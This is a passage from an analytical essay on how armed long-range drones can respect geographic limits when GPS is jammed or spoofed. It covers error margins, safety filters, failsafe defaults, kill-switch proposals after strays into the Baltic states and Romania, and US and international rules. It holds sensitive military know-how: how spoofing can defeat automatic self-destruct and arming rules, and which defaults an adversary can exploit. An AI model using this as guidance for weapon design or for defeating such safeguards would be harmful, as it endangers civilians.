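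A designer could instead assume the largest offset that an attacker could build up unnoticed since the last independent fix. At 3 metres per second, roughly the rate in Chen and colleagues' simulations, the offset would reach almost 11 kilometres in an hour. Jamming is easier to plan for because the owner can measure in advance how quickly the drone's dead reckoning drifts. The margin still becomes large, but the monitor can detect when to widen it.

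### Red Square on 9 May 2026

Ukraine has published the coordinates of an area that its weapons were not to strike. On 8 May 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky signed decree 374/2026, which "permitted" Russia's Victory Day parade in Moscow the next day and excluded Red Square from Ukraine's weapons plans while it lasted. Ukrinform's *Zelensky signs decree excluding Red Square from Ukrainian strike plans during parade* (2026) gives the area's four corners to six decimal places, the first at 55.754413° north and 37.617733° east.

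The corners enclose an area of about 310 by 125 metres, or 0.040 square kilometres, with a perimeter of 0.88 kilometres. The last decimal place of each latitude represents about 11 centimetres, far finer than the accuracy of any long-range drone.

Suppose a drone had to stay out of this area and its position could be off by a distance m in any direction. The monitor would need to keep the position estimate at least m from the polygon, even before allowing for reaction and turning. For a shape without inward corners, the protected area becomes

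A + P·m + π·m²

where A is the original area and P its perimeter. The second term adds a strip along each side, and the third adds the rounded corners, which together make a full circle.

| Possible position error | Protected area | Compared with the polygon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.040 km² | 1 |
| 20 m | 0.059 km² | 1.5 times |
| 500 m | 1.3 km² | about 30 times |
| 2 km | 14 km² | about 360 times |
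| 5 km | 83 km² | about 2,100 times |

The last row shows the margin a drone would need if its position error were 5% of the distance flown and it had flown 100 kilometres since its last fix. The shape of Red Square would hardly affect the protected area, which would be almost a circle with a radius of just over 5 kilometres. An order to spare the square would therefore also keep that drone out of the neighbouring Kremlin and the rest of central Moscow.

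The same error has the opposite effect on a keep-in area. If a drone must stay within a strip 10 kilometres wide, the monitor has to move both edges inwards, leaving a usable width of

10 − 2m kilometres

With a position error of 5% of the distance flown, after 50 kilometres without a fix the monitor can confirm that the drone is inside its permitted area only within a strip 5 kilometres wide. After 100 kilometres, no such strip remains. Even if the drone is exactly in the middle of the area, the monitor cannot confirm that it is inside, so it has to trigger the override everywhere or accept some risk of missing a breach.

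The decree governed planning. Oliynyk (2026), in *Ukraine officially allows Russia to hold Victory Day parade in Moscow*, quotes it as removing the square from the "operational plan for the use of Ukrainian weapons". Neither account indicates that any drone carried the polygon in its software. Planners could comply by choosing no targets inside the polygon, which navigation errors wouldn't affect. Those errors could still affect where a weapon landed, so a drone sent to a target 1 kilometre from the square with a position error of 5 kilometres might have hit the square. The quoted text gives a start time, 10:00 Kyiv time, but no end time. A planner can wait for the parade to end, but software on a drone would need an end time set in advance.

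### Escape time

A drone that detects spoofing and ignores the satellites has a limited time before its position becomes too uncertain to use. Wan, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *A Safety Constrained Control Framework for UAVs in GPS Denied Environment*, use this "escape time" as a deadline for leaving the spoofer's range. It runs from the start of the attack, not from its detection, and ends when the drone can no longer be confident that its position error is below a chosen limit. Along one axis, that happens when

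kσ > ζ

where ζ is the largest tolerable error. This is the position part of the margin again, with the size fixed in advance and time as the unknown.

In Wan and colleagues' simulation, the drone stops using GPS when it detects an attack and navigates by measuring its own movement. Meanwhile, it estimates the spoofer's location from signal strength readings taken in different places, since the counterfeit signal weakens with the square of distance. The drone then plans a route out of the spoofer's range and back towards its destination.

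With a tolerable error of 3 units, the escape time was 12.5 seconds, or 125 steps of a tenth of a second. The drone escaped in time when the spoofer's range was 10, 30, 50 or 70 units. In another test, the attack began when the drone was already close to the spoofer, and the drone escaped 1.1 seconds too late.

The simulated attack was easy to detect because it suddenly shifted the position on each axis by ten times the typical GPS error. A slow attack could use up most of the escape time before any alarm, and the drone would then start its escape from a false position.

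Distance is a bigger problem in Ukraine. A drone that can tolerate an error of 500 metres and drifts by 5% of the distance flown can fly 10 kilometres before it exceeds the limit. From the middle of the 60-kilometre strip of Russian electronic warfare along the border, it would have to fly 30 kilometres in either direction to get out. The shortest way out may also lead into a forbidden area. The route planner could treat that area as another constraint, but then there might be no route that met the deadline.

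### Safety guarantees with false sensor data

More recent research tries to guarantee that a drone stays inside its boundary even while some of its sensor data are false. Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, start with an ordinary safety filter, which changes the autopilot's command as little as possible while limiting how quickly the drone may approach the boundary. If h is the remaining distance, the filter requires

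h(next step) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now)

where γ is between 0 and 1. With a γ of 0.2, a drone 10 metres from the boundary must still be at least 8 metres away at the next step, so it slows down as it gets closer.

The secure version doesn't assume that any particular sensor is correct. It leaves out each measurement in turn, uses the others to calculate where the drone could be, and discards combinations that don't fit the drone's recent motion. It then chooses a command that is safe for every remaining position. If one position source puts the drone 4 metres from the boundary and another puts it 1 metre away, and both fit the motion, the filter has to allow for the shorter distance.

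Tan and colleagues tested this on a real quadcopter inside a square 6 metres across. When they shifted one of its two position signals by 1.5 metres, the ordinary filter let the drone fly out, while the secure filter kept it in. The secure filter also worked when they froze the signal at a constant value or scaled it down, but it was more cautious than necessary on one side of the square because it couldn't rule out the false position.

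The guarantee covers one false measurement out of eight, and only if a safe command always exists. If there was none, the drone received a command to stop, which an aeroplane can't do. In the flight test, the two position signals were copies of the same data, and the team altered one in software. A real spoofer would normally falsify both the north-south and east-west positions in every satellite receiver on the drone, so more than one measurement would be false and the two receivers would agree. To benefit from this filter, a drone would need a second position source that the spoofer couldn't reach. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the theory to a wider class of vehicles.

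*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) compares two ways for a monitor to use a worst-case position. In the simulation, about 65 delivery drones at a time used a trained controller to stay at least 100 metres apart by speeding up or slowing down. A simulated attacker could falsify positions by up to 60 metres along each axis and chose errors that made dangerous encounters look safe. One monitor calculated the worst case and overrode any command that broke a safety rule. The other gave the worst-case positions to the controller, which then selected the command.

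Overriding the controller's commands made almost no difference, but feeding it worst-case positions cut near-collisions by 90%, from an average of 0.24 to 0.02 per simulation run. According to Zongo and Wei, the override rule checked only the next second, so it interrupted a controller that had learned to resolve encounters over many seconds.

The results also show that a margin can be too small or too large. When the monitor assumed errors of only 6 metres, near-collisions stayed high once the real errors reached about 15 metres. Assuming errors of 42 metres worked well across the range, and cut near-collisions by 89% even when the real errors were 60 metres. But when satellite navigation was accurate, the same assumption raised near-collisions from 0.02 to 0.08 per run, because the controller reacted to dangers that weren't there.

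Avoiding moving aircraft is a different task from respecting a fixed border, so these findings don't mean that a geofence monitor should never override the autopilot. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, overriding the autopilot's commands worked well for one drone and four straight edges. An override also helps with certification, because engineers can prove that each command satisfies a stated rule without analysing the trained controller. However, the proof depends on an assumed bound on position error, and a spoofer that pushes the error past that bound can take the drone across the border while every command satisfies the rule.

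## What should a weapon do when it does not know where it is and no operator can reach it?

When a monitor can't confirm an armed drone's position, it must either trigger some action or let the flight continue. Without a link to an operator, the drone does whatever somebody programmed before launch. Every option can cause harm. If a strike drone lands in the wrong field, for example, it leaves a warhead there, whereas a camera drone would only be a nuisance.

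No default helps against spoofing that the software doesn't detect, because no failsafe starts.

### Six defaults compared

| Default | Harm if the loss is accidental | What an adversary gains by causing it |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the mission | The drone flies on by dead reckoning and may strike the wrong place or cross a border with a live warhead | Jamming doesn't end the attack, but it may make the drone miss or stray into a neutral country |
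| Hold or circle | It drifts with the wind until its battery or fuel runs out, then crashes, perhaps armed | The attack ends, and air defences get an easy target |
| Land | It comes down on whatever is below and leaves live explosives there | The adversary may capture it intact, with its software and any secret keys |
| Attempt return | An armed drone flies towards its own side with a growing position error | The attack ends, and the drone's path may reveal where its crew is |
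| Disarm and fly on | It crashes without exploding, if disarming works, and leaves an unexploded warhead | One jammer neutralises every such drone in range, and the adversary can collect the wreckage |
| Self-destruct | It explodes wherever it is, and debris falls on whatever is below | One jammer destroys every such drone in range, though little is left to capture |

Disarming the warhead usually does the least damage over a populated area, although the aircraft still comes down. A 200-kilogram drone flying at 185 kilometres an hour, about the weight and speed of a Shahed, has a kinetic energy of about 0.26 megajoules. A warhead equivalent to 50 kilograms of TNT would release about 210 megajoules, some 800 times as much. The falling drone would be very unlikely to destroy a building, but it could still kill someone or start a fire with its fuel, and a bomb disposal team would have to deal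 with the warhead.

Some of these actions are reversible. A circling drone can resume its mission when the satellite signal comes back, and a disarmed one can rearm if its designers allow it. Self-destruction is final, and landing in enemy territory effectively is too. Jamming often leaves gaps in which a receiver gets a valid fix, so it makes sense to try a reversible action first. But an adversary could jam the drone until it disarms and then spoof it so that it rearms in the wrong place, so a satellite fix alone should not be enough to rearm it.

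### Disarm or continue

If a drone disarms whenever it loses a trusted position, the other side can protect a target with a jammer alone, and may learn of the rule by examining one captured drone. If the drone continues, jamming won't stop it, but it may hit a hospital 2 kilometres from its target or an oil depot in the wrong country. Better software can't remove this trade-off as long as satellites are the drone's only source of absolute position fixes.

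The military cost of disarming depends on how the weapon finds its target. Suppose a drone flies to stored coordinates and its position error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ along each axis. The chance that it lands within a distance r of the target is

P = 1 − exp(−r² / 2σ²)

A drone crossing the 60-kilometre strip of Russian electronic warfare without a fix might build up a σ of about 1 kilometre. If it has to land within 20 metres of a single building, P is about 0.0002, or one in 5,000. If the target is a refinery with a radius of 500 metres, P is about 12%.

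When the target is the building, the attacker loses almost nothing by disarming the drone, because jamming means it would almost certainly hit something else, usually within 2 kilometres of the target. The disarmed drone can still have some military value if it flies on, because the defenders can't tell that it is harmless and may waste a missile on it.

Disarming is a much greater loss if the drone has a camera that can recognise the refinery. An error of 1 kilometre may then not matter, because the camera can correct it during the final approach. A rule that disarms the drone on the way prevents an attack that would probably have worked. The choice is therefore hardest for a weapon that recognises targets well but navigates poorly, because it can hit an oil depot accurately but cannot tell which country the depot is in.

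### Changing the default during the flight

A drone could have a different default for each phase of its mission. Shortly after launch, the position error is small and the drone is over its own side's territory, so it can disarm and try to return. Over enemy territory, it can fly on with its warhead disarmed. Near the target, it can arm and attack if its camera recognises what it was sent to hit.

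Software normally works out the phase from the position, so if a spoofer makes a drone compute that it is near its target, the drone will apply its attack rules over the wrong town. The owner can avoid this by tying each phase to elapsed time, but wind changes how far the drone flies in a given time, so the phases need wide margins.

Stricter defaults near borders and cities have the same problem, because the software needs a position to tell what is near. The strict zone also has to grow with the possible error. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) reports that some of Ukraine's targets on the Baltic are up to 1,000 kilometres from Ukrainian territory. A drone that drifted by 2% over that distance would be 20 kilometres off. To protect Estonia, the strict zone would have to extend 20 kilometres into Russia. That is nearly half the distance from the Auvere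 power plant, just inside Estonia, to the port of Ust-Luga. A jammer in that zone could neutralise every drone that flew through it.

Planners can get some of the same protection by moving the route. In May 2026 Hanno Pevkur, then Estonia's defence minister, told Ukraine to send its drones "as far from NATO territory as possible", according to WTOP News' *Europe faces stray Ukrainian drones as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports* (2026). A longer route uses more fuel, and it may expose the drones to more air defence, because Russia avoids firing in Estonia's direction.

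It is better to require a recent absolute position fix before the weapon arms, because arming then doesn't depend on an old position estimate. The owner first decides how large a position error is acceptable when the weapon arms. If the limit is 500 metres and the estimate drifts by 2% of the distance flown, the weapon must have had a fix within the last 25 kilometres, or about eight minutes' flight at 185 kilometres an hour. The fix must come from a source that a satellite spoofer can't falsify, such as a camera image matched to a map.

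With this rule, jamming satellite navigation no longer stops the attack by itself, because the drone can still arm after a good match. Thick cloud or a landscape too changed or too uniform to match would stop it. A false match could also arm the drone in the wrong place. The software can reduce this risk by requiring two matches a few kilometres apart and checking that the distance and direction between them agree with the drone's measured movement. That doesn't help if both matches are wrong by the same distance in the same direction, as could happen along a motorway with evenly spaced junctions.

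Keeping the warhead disarmed until late in the flight would also limit the damage when a drone strays. The drone that came down in Latvia's Krāslava district in March detonated, Military Times reports, and the head of Estonia's armed forces was fairly confident that the one at Auvere carried explosives. Nobody has published how either warhead was armed. If the warheads had needed a position fix late in the flight to arm, and the drones hadn't obtained one, they would probably have crashed without exploding.

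The cheapest attack drones can't meet this condition. Their terminal guidance follows a patch of the camera image without computing a position, and adding a map matcher would raise their price. The practical safeguard for these drones is an operator whose link still works.

### Estonia's proposal for a kill switch

In May 2026, after a drone hit the oil depot in Rēzekne, Pevkur said he and his Ukrainian counterpart had discussed building self-destruct systems into Ukraine's long-range drones. Euromaidan Press' *Estonia tells Ukraine to control its own drones* quotes him telling the Estonian broadcaster ERR that if "a drone is deviating from its course", it is possible to destroy it "remotely and automatically". Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Send Air Defense Experts to Baltic states* (2026), which draws on the same ERR report, says self-destruct systems were one of several measures the ministers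 reviewed.

Pevkur's phrase covers two different mechanisms. To destroy a drone remotely, someone has to notice that it has strayed and send it a command. This is hard near the Estonian border, because the neighbours may see the drone late or not at all, and by then it may have no working link to Ukraine. Latvian radar picked up the Krāslava drone only about ten minutes before impact. In that time, Latvia would have had to warn Ukraine, and Ukraine would have had to identify the drone as its own and get a command through to it. In August 2026, drone wreckage turned up near Aakre in Estonia, and the authorities still don't know when that drone arrived, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026).

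Ukraine could in principle give its neighbours the destruct code. A transmitter 10 kilometres from a drone delivers a signal 100 times stronger than an equally powerful one 100 kilometres away, so an Estonian station might reach a drone that a Ukrainian one could not. But if Russia obtained or forged the code, it could destroy drones on their way to Russian targets. Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, already feared that Russia could take control of Ukrainian drones and send them at civilians.

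The automatic version needs no link, but it detects a deviation by using the position that is in doubt. Its result therefore depends on why the drone strayed:

- If jamming or spoofing carries the drone off course, its position estimate can stay on the planned route, and the switch doesn't trigger.
- If planners entered the wrong route, the drone follows it accurately. A switch that looks for deviation from the route won't react, though a boundary stored separately would.
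- If damage or a control fault pushes the drone off course while its navigation still works, the switch triggers as intended.
- If the drone strays under jamming and then gets genuine satellite fixes again over Estonia, the software can discover that it has crossed. The switch could then work, but by that point the drone might be able to turn round and fly back out.

Russian interference is the leading explanation for the crossings, so the automatic switch would probably miss many of the cases it was meant for. It would also give Russia a new way to defend its ports, because a sudden false position far from the route could make a drone destroy itself over Russia if the drone's estimator accepted that position. The governor of Russia's Leningrad region said that air defences shot down more than 60 Ukrainian drones during one attack in May. Russia would have used less ammunition if spoofing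 could have made some of those drones destroy themselves.

Whichever version triggers the explosion, the debris lands near the drone's true position. An explosion 1,000 metres up is probably less dangerous to people below than an armed drone hitting a house. But many of these drones fly much lower to avoid radar. At 100 metres, a blast could hurt people on the ground, and large pieces would fall within seconds.

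### The naval drone in Constanța

In June 2026, a Ukrainian naval drone's self-destruct charge went off in the wrong place. *Ukraine confirms loss of control over four naval drones* (Popescu, 2026) reports that Ukraine told Romania it had lost contact with four Sargan-3000 drone boats near Sevastopol on the afternoon of 4 June, probably because of Russian electronic warfare. The boats were about 250 kilometres from the Romanian coast and heading for the eastern Black Sea.

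At 06:20 the next morning, staff of Romania's sea rescue agency found one of them at berth 78 in the port of Constanța, according to Інше ТВ's *У Румунії після детонації українського морського дрона задумались, а чи готова Констанца* (2026), which relays an account from the Ukrainian site Defence Express. Ukraine warned at about 10:00 that the boat had a self-destruct mechanism, and it exploded at 10:28 without hurting anyone. The boat had travelled more than 6.5 kilometres inside the port, making several turns. If it had gone a little further, it could have reached an oil terminal or a store of nitrogen fertiliser. The other three boats also destroyed themselves, out at sea.

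Defence Express reported that control was lost at around 6 a.m., twenty minutes before the discovery, which is hard to reconcile with a boat already deep inside the port. The time that Ukraine gave Romania fits better and implies an average speed of roughly 14 to 20 kilometres an hour overnight. Kyiv said the boat had drifted, but wind and current rarely move a boat that fast, so its engine was probably running. If so, it was heading west although its mission was to the east.

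All four boats self-destructed, but the one in Constanța did so inside a civilian port, at least 16 hours after Ukraine lost contact with it. The published accounts don't explain what triggered the explosion. It could have been a timer or a command that finally got through.

Radu Miruță, Romania's interim defence minister, then proposed tying the explosion to a place. In Digi24's *Radu Miruță vrea să le ceară ucrainenilor ca dronele marine să se*, he argues that the boats carry many electronic components from which their makers or controllers can tell where they are. A boat that has lost contact should therefore detonate by itself on reaching the edge of Romania's territorial waters, 12 nautical miles out. (Kyiv Independent's *Romania wants Ukrainian naval drones to self-detonate when nearing its territorial waters* gives the distance as 12 miles from the territorial waters, which would put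 the explosion about twice as far from the coast.)

The Russian state news agency TASS, citing Digi24, reports in *Romania demands Ukraine program UAVs to self-destruct* that Miruță sent a formal request to Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. Miruță said that zones programmed in advance would work even without a link. That is true if the boat's computed position is correct. If Russian interference with satellite navigation had sent the Constanța boat west, its software might not have computed that it was near Romania.

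By 13 July he had added that the boat should check that it isn't near critical infrastructure before exploding (Moldovan, 2026, *Radu Miruță*). This condition would have been useful in Constanța, but the check also needs a position, or a camera that recognises an oil terminal. If the boat detects a terminal nearby and doesn't explode, it remains beside the terminal, still armed.

A line 12 nautical miles from the coast also does not protect anything farther out to sea. In another case, a Romanian F-16 used its cannon to destroy an explosive-laden naval drone a few hundred metres from work on the Neptun Deep gas project, 80 miles east of Constanța. Calea Europeană's *Dronă marină încărcată cu explozibil, distrusă de un F-16 românesc* reports that several hundred people were working on the platform. Ukraine confirmed to Romania that the drone wasn't Ukrainian. Even a boat programmed with Miruță's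 rule would have reached the platform long before the line at which it would explode.

A boat has a safer default than an aircraft because it can stop its engine and disarm. At 2 kilometres an hour, it would take about five days to drift 250 kilometres, which would leave time to warn ships and find it. But a drifting boat is a hazard in a busy shipping lane, even with its warhead disarmed. It could also open valves and sink, which would put it out of the enemy's reach if the water were deep enough.

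### Ukraine's response

There is no public evidence that Ukraine has adopted either the Estonian or the Romanian proposal. When a journalist in Tallinn asked President Zelenskyy on 9 June whether Ukraine would respond to the incidents, he offered to send expert teams to help catch stray drones and suggested a "drone deal" to regulate the cooperation, but he did not address changing the drones' software. European Pravda's *Zelenskyy explains how Ukraine can help Baltic states deal with stray drones* (2026) also quotes him as saying that Russia alters the course of Ukrainian drones only in isolated cases.

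*Russia Is Redirecting Ukrainian Drones Into NATO Airspace* (2026), published by UNITED24 Media, an outlet that supports the Ukrainian war effort, also recommends better detection, cheaper air defences and cooperation on resisting electronic warfare. Ukraine and Romania have set up a direct communication channel, which Romania used to check the origin of the drone at Neptun Deep. A warning over such a channel can help people get away from a stray weapon, as Ukraine's warning may have done in Constanța.

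Sytas and Golubkova report that drones were still straying in November. Some of them may still have had a kill switch, because an automatic one could have missed the border crossing. Ukraine also has a good reason to keep any such system secret, since Russia could imitate the trigger if it were published. In December, Pevkur's successor, Martin Herem, talked about radar, acoustic sensors and air defence.

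### Limits that need no coordinates

Some limits keep working when position is unknown because they depend on something else. The simplest is the fuel supply, or a timer that ends the flight. Either one limits how far the drone can go in any direction, but it can't steer the drone away from a border along the route, and it has to be loose enough to allow for wind. A timer for a flight of 1,000 kilometres at 185 kilometres an hour must run for 6.7 hours to allow for a headwind of 10 metres per second. With a tailwind of the same strength, the drone could fly almost 1,500 kilometres in that time. The warhead should be disarmed before the fuel or time runs out and the drone comes down.

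A fibre-optic cable sets a much firmer limit. While the cable holds, a drone on a 20-kilometre cable can't get more than 20 kilometres from the cable's fixed end, whatever position its satellite receiver computes. Going by Vivdych's figures, most drones in Ukraine's National Guard already have this limit without any programming. If the cable breaks, the drone loses both the limit and its link to the operator, and it carries out its default action.

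Time windows need an onboard clock that takes no corrections from satellites during the flight. A cheap quartz clock accurate to 20 parts per million gains or loses less than half a second in six hours. A drone can use such a clock to observe a curfew or a ceasefire, but not to determine whether it is over a hospital.

The clock can also delay arming. On the same 1,000-kilometre route, a drone with the strongest tailwind would arrive after about 4.5 hours, so the clock could keep every warhead disarmed until then. A drone with the strongest headwind would have flown about 670 kilometres by then. A drone that strayed into south-eastern Latvia, very roughly halfway to Ust-Luga, would probably still be unarmed, but one that reached north-eastern Estonia might be armed.

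Camera recognition can replace a target's coordinates, but it works better for permitted targets than for forbidden ones. If a drone may attack only what it recognises as a radar vehicle, it usually doesn't attack when recognition fails. If it may attack anything it doesn't recognise as a hospital, the same kind of failure can lead it to strike one. From above, a hospital often looks like any other large building, and smoke or damage may hide its markings.

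Recognising the target also does not show that it is in the right country, since an oil depot in Latvia can look much like one in Russia.

Arming only after a terrain match deals with this better. Before launch, the crew stores pictures or height profiles of a distinctive stretch of ground a few kilometres short of the target, and the warhead stays disarmed until the drone's sensors match the ground below to this data. This still checks position, but only at one place the crew has chosen and without satellites. If the stretch ends 10 kilometres before the target and the drone then drifts by 2% of the distance it flies, it will arrive about 200 metres off, before any camera correction.

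A terrain match can replace a wide keep-in area as the condition for an attack. If the drone drifts so far that it never passes over the chosen ground, it never arms, which is the right result for the people under its actual path. A terrain match can't keep an unarmed drone out of a neighbour's airspace, and it can't protect a hospital 100 metres from the target without a more accurate check close to impact.

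### Why commanders remove limits, and why they want them

A commander has strong reasons to remove a rule that keeps aborting attacks. Every aborted flight uses up a drone and endangers the crew for nothing, and a mobile target may be gone before the next attempt. If the drone lands in enemy territory, the enemy may also learn how it works. Ukrainian crews switched off much of their drones' automation under jamming in 2023.

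Suppose a unit launches 1,000 long-range drones and 20 of them would stray into a neutral country, which is about the upper end of the rate for Estonia in 2026. If a limit prevents all 20 crossings but also aborts 10% of the other flights, the unit loses 98 attacks. A commander judged by targets hit would want to remove the limit. If it wrongly aborted only 1% of the other flights, the unit would lose about 10 attacks, and the argument for removing it would be much weaker.

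Commanders also want weapons that stay in the area they are sent to. An armed drone that turns back without knowing its position endangers its own crew, and one that wanders along the front can hit friendly troops. Units that share a sector can plan around each other's drones only if those drones stay in their assigned areas. A drone that strays also misses its target, as when one sent to hit Ust-Luga crashes in Estonia.

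A brigade notices at once when an over-cautious failsafe loses it a drone, but the consequences of a stray drone often affect mainly diplomats and neighbouring governments. Stray drones contributed to the fall of Latvia's government and drew public criticism from Baltic ministers whose countries support Ukraine. Estonia also has to pay for detection and defence. Herem said that keeping its means of destroying drones ready around the clock in peacetime would take more than 1,000 people serving throughout the year.

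Governments therefore have more reason to insist on limits than the crews who have to fly with them, and a crew can often switch a limit off. Crews are more likely to leave a limit on if it rarely interferes with a sound attack. Late arming is promising because a drone that navigates well loses nothing by carrying a disarmed warhead for most of the flight. But if clouds keep causing drones to fail the terrain match, their crew will be tempted to switch off late arming too.

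## What do law and military policy require of geographic limits that can fail?

The United States requires its forces to have confidence that their autonomous weapons will attack only within an intended area and time. The Red Cross wants similar limits to bind every country, and states have discussed them at the United Nations for years. Such limits keep some human control over a weapon that nobody is steering, because a person has chosen where and when it may attack. But a weapon operating alone still depends on its position estimate to stay within that area.

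### The American rule on area and time

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous weapons, which select their own targets, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. Testing, training and tactics must provide "sufficient confidence" that these weapons "complete engagements within a timeframe and geographic area" consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that can't do this must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before it continues.

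In the 2012 version of its policy, the Department of Defense required only a time limit. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that the department later added a geographic limit but also softened the wording around it. Testing and training once had to "ensure" the result and now have to give sufficient confidence in it.

The rule doesn't require a geofence, so a unit could instead keep attacks inside the intended area by limiting the fuel load or requiring a terrain match before arming. Since the sentence is about engagements, it doesn't clearly cover a drone that crosses a neighbour's airspace without attacking. The directive also exempts munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided ones, and this exemption probably covers a fibre-optic drone that a pilot flies all the way to its target.

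In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), doesn't mention geographic limits, but it does require military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and to take corrective action. Nobody can do either for a drone that has lost its link. The deadline passed by the end of September, and by early December there was no public report of a new version, though the Pentagon may have issued one without announcing it.

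Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks within the area they were sent to search. If they may, the area's boundary is most of what remains of the commander's original choice. With a position error of 2 kilometres, the swarm would be hunting partly on ground the commander never chose.

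### When the position is false and the link is down

A weapon can stop or ask for instructions only if it detects that something is wrong, and asking also requires a working link.

| Position estimate | Link working | Link down |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | The weapon stops at the edge of the area or asks the operator | The weapon stops by itself |
| Missing | The operator may recognise the place on video and decide | The weapon has to end the attack |
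| False and undetected | The software has no reason to ask, but the operator may notice and abort | The weapon may attack outside the area while its own records show it inside |

When a drone has lost both its position and its link, the rule requires it to end the engagement but not necessarily the flight. The designer can have it disarm its warhead and fly on, or have it circle. A self-destruct system like those proposed by Estonian and Romanian ministers would also comply, but the rule doesn't require one.

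When a weapon has a false position and no link, whether it complies depends on what being "unable" to stay within its area means. A spoofed attack outside the area breaks the rule if the word refers to the weapon's actual position, but not if it refers to what the software can detect. The first reading fits better because the directive's stated purpose is to reduce failures that lead to unintended attacks. Under that reading, designers have to show before the weapon enters service that it will probably not attack outside its area even when its position is false.

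### Testing under jamming

The Department of Defense requires weapons to work as expected in realistic conditions, against an adaptive opponent using realistic countermeasures. Its director of operational testing must consider possible enemy action when judging whether the tests were adequate. Weapons that use AI must also withstand spoofing, which here could include tricking a camera as well as a satellite receiver. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the 2012 directive named jamming, spoofing and degraded communications among the causes of failure. A test programme that left out satellite interference would therefore be hard to defend.

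How much testing gives "sufficient confidence" is a harder question. Suppose a weapon has a chance p of attacking outside its area when somebody spoofs it. The chance that it passes n independent trials without doing so is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Testers can rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence if a weapon with that rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing all n trials, which requires n ≈ 3/p. Showing that the weapon fails in fewer than one in 100 spoofed flights therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing fewer than one in 1,000 takes about 3,000. Few programmes could afford that many real flights, so most of the trials would have to be simulations. The result also applies only to the kinds of spoofing tested, so a weapon that rejected sudden jumps in position in all 3,000 trials may still accept a slow drift.

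Interference also changes after a weapon enters service. If the armed forces modify an approved autonomous weapon and expect it to face substantially different countermeasures, senior officials must review it again. If an unmodified weapon is sent somewhere with heavier spoofing, the safeguard is a duty to monitor whether the changed conditions call for more testing.

Some evidence suggests that this monitoring may be patchy. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office questioned officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including systems that identify targets. Six had identified risks in using their systems in the field, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems continuously after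 deployment. The survey measured the projects against a 2021 memo on responsible AI, not Directive 3000.09, and some projects were at an early stage.

### The Red Cross and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has recommended since 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict and those designed or used to attack people. It wants limits on the types of target other autonomous weapons may attack, and on the duration, geographical scope and scale of their use. The user can better know who and what a weapon may encounter when the area is smaller and the time shorter.

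Under jamming, the limit on duration helps enforce the limit on area, because an internal clock works without satellites. In 20 minutes, a drone flying at a Shahed's speed can get at most about 74 kilometres from its launch site, even with a tailwind of 10 metres per second. But a 20-minute limit can't be used for a strike on an oil port 1,000 kilometres away, and the flights that have ended in the Baltic states were long ones.

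The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. In 2023 its group of governmental experts agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the duration, geographical scope and scale of a weapon's operation. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) reports that, before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, the experts also agreed on elements of possible rules without deciding whether they would be binding.

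The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the experts have two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, pointing out that 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee a month earlier.

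About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one, while Russia obstructed the talks, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї* (2026), which cites The Guardian.

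A duty to limit a weapon's geographical scope would leave open whether the limit must hold when an opponent falsifies the weapon's position. Negotiators could settle this by requiring states to test the limit against foreseeable interference. Without such a requirement, a state could comply by programming a boundary into the weapon even if spoofing could easily defeat it.

### What an attacker has to foresee

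The law of armed conflict applies to these weapons. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds Russia and Ukraine. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of the same duties. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. The treaty prohibits attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm compared with the expected military advantage. It also prohibits attacks with a weapon that can't be directed at a specific military target.

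The law judges a commander by the information reasonably available at the time. Spoofing that nobody could have expected may therefore excuse a mistake, but where spoofing is routine, the commander has to allow for it when deciding whether to attack.

Suppose a crew attacks a target 200 metres from the centre of a hospital whose grounds extend 100 metres in every direction. With good satellite fixes, the weapon's error is typically 10 metres along each axis, and it will almost never hit the grounds. Under jamming, the typical error rises to 200 metres, and about 7% of shots land in the grounds. If jamming affects one shot in 100, the overall chance of hitting the grounds is about one in 1,400. If it affects four in five, the chance is about one in 17. A commander who knows that jamming is heavy therefore has much more civilian harm to weigh.

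Whether a weapon can be directed at its target also depends on the conditions of use. A drone that crosses Russia's jammed border strip without a position fix has almost no chance of hitting a chosen building, so it is hard to describe sending it into a town as an attack on that building. It has a better chance of hitting a large refinery, and whether the attack is lawful then depends more on what surrounds the refinery.

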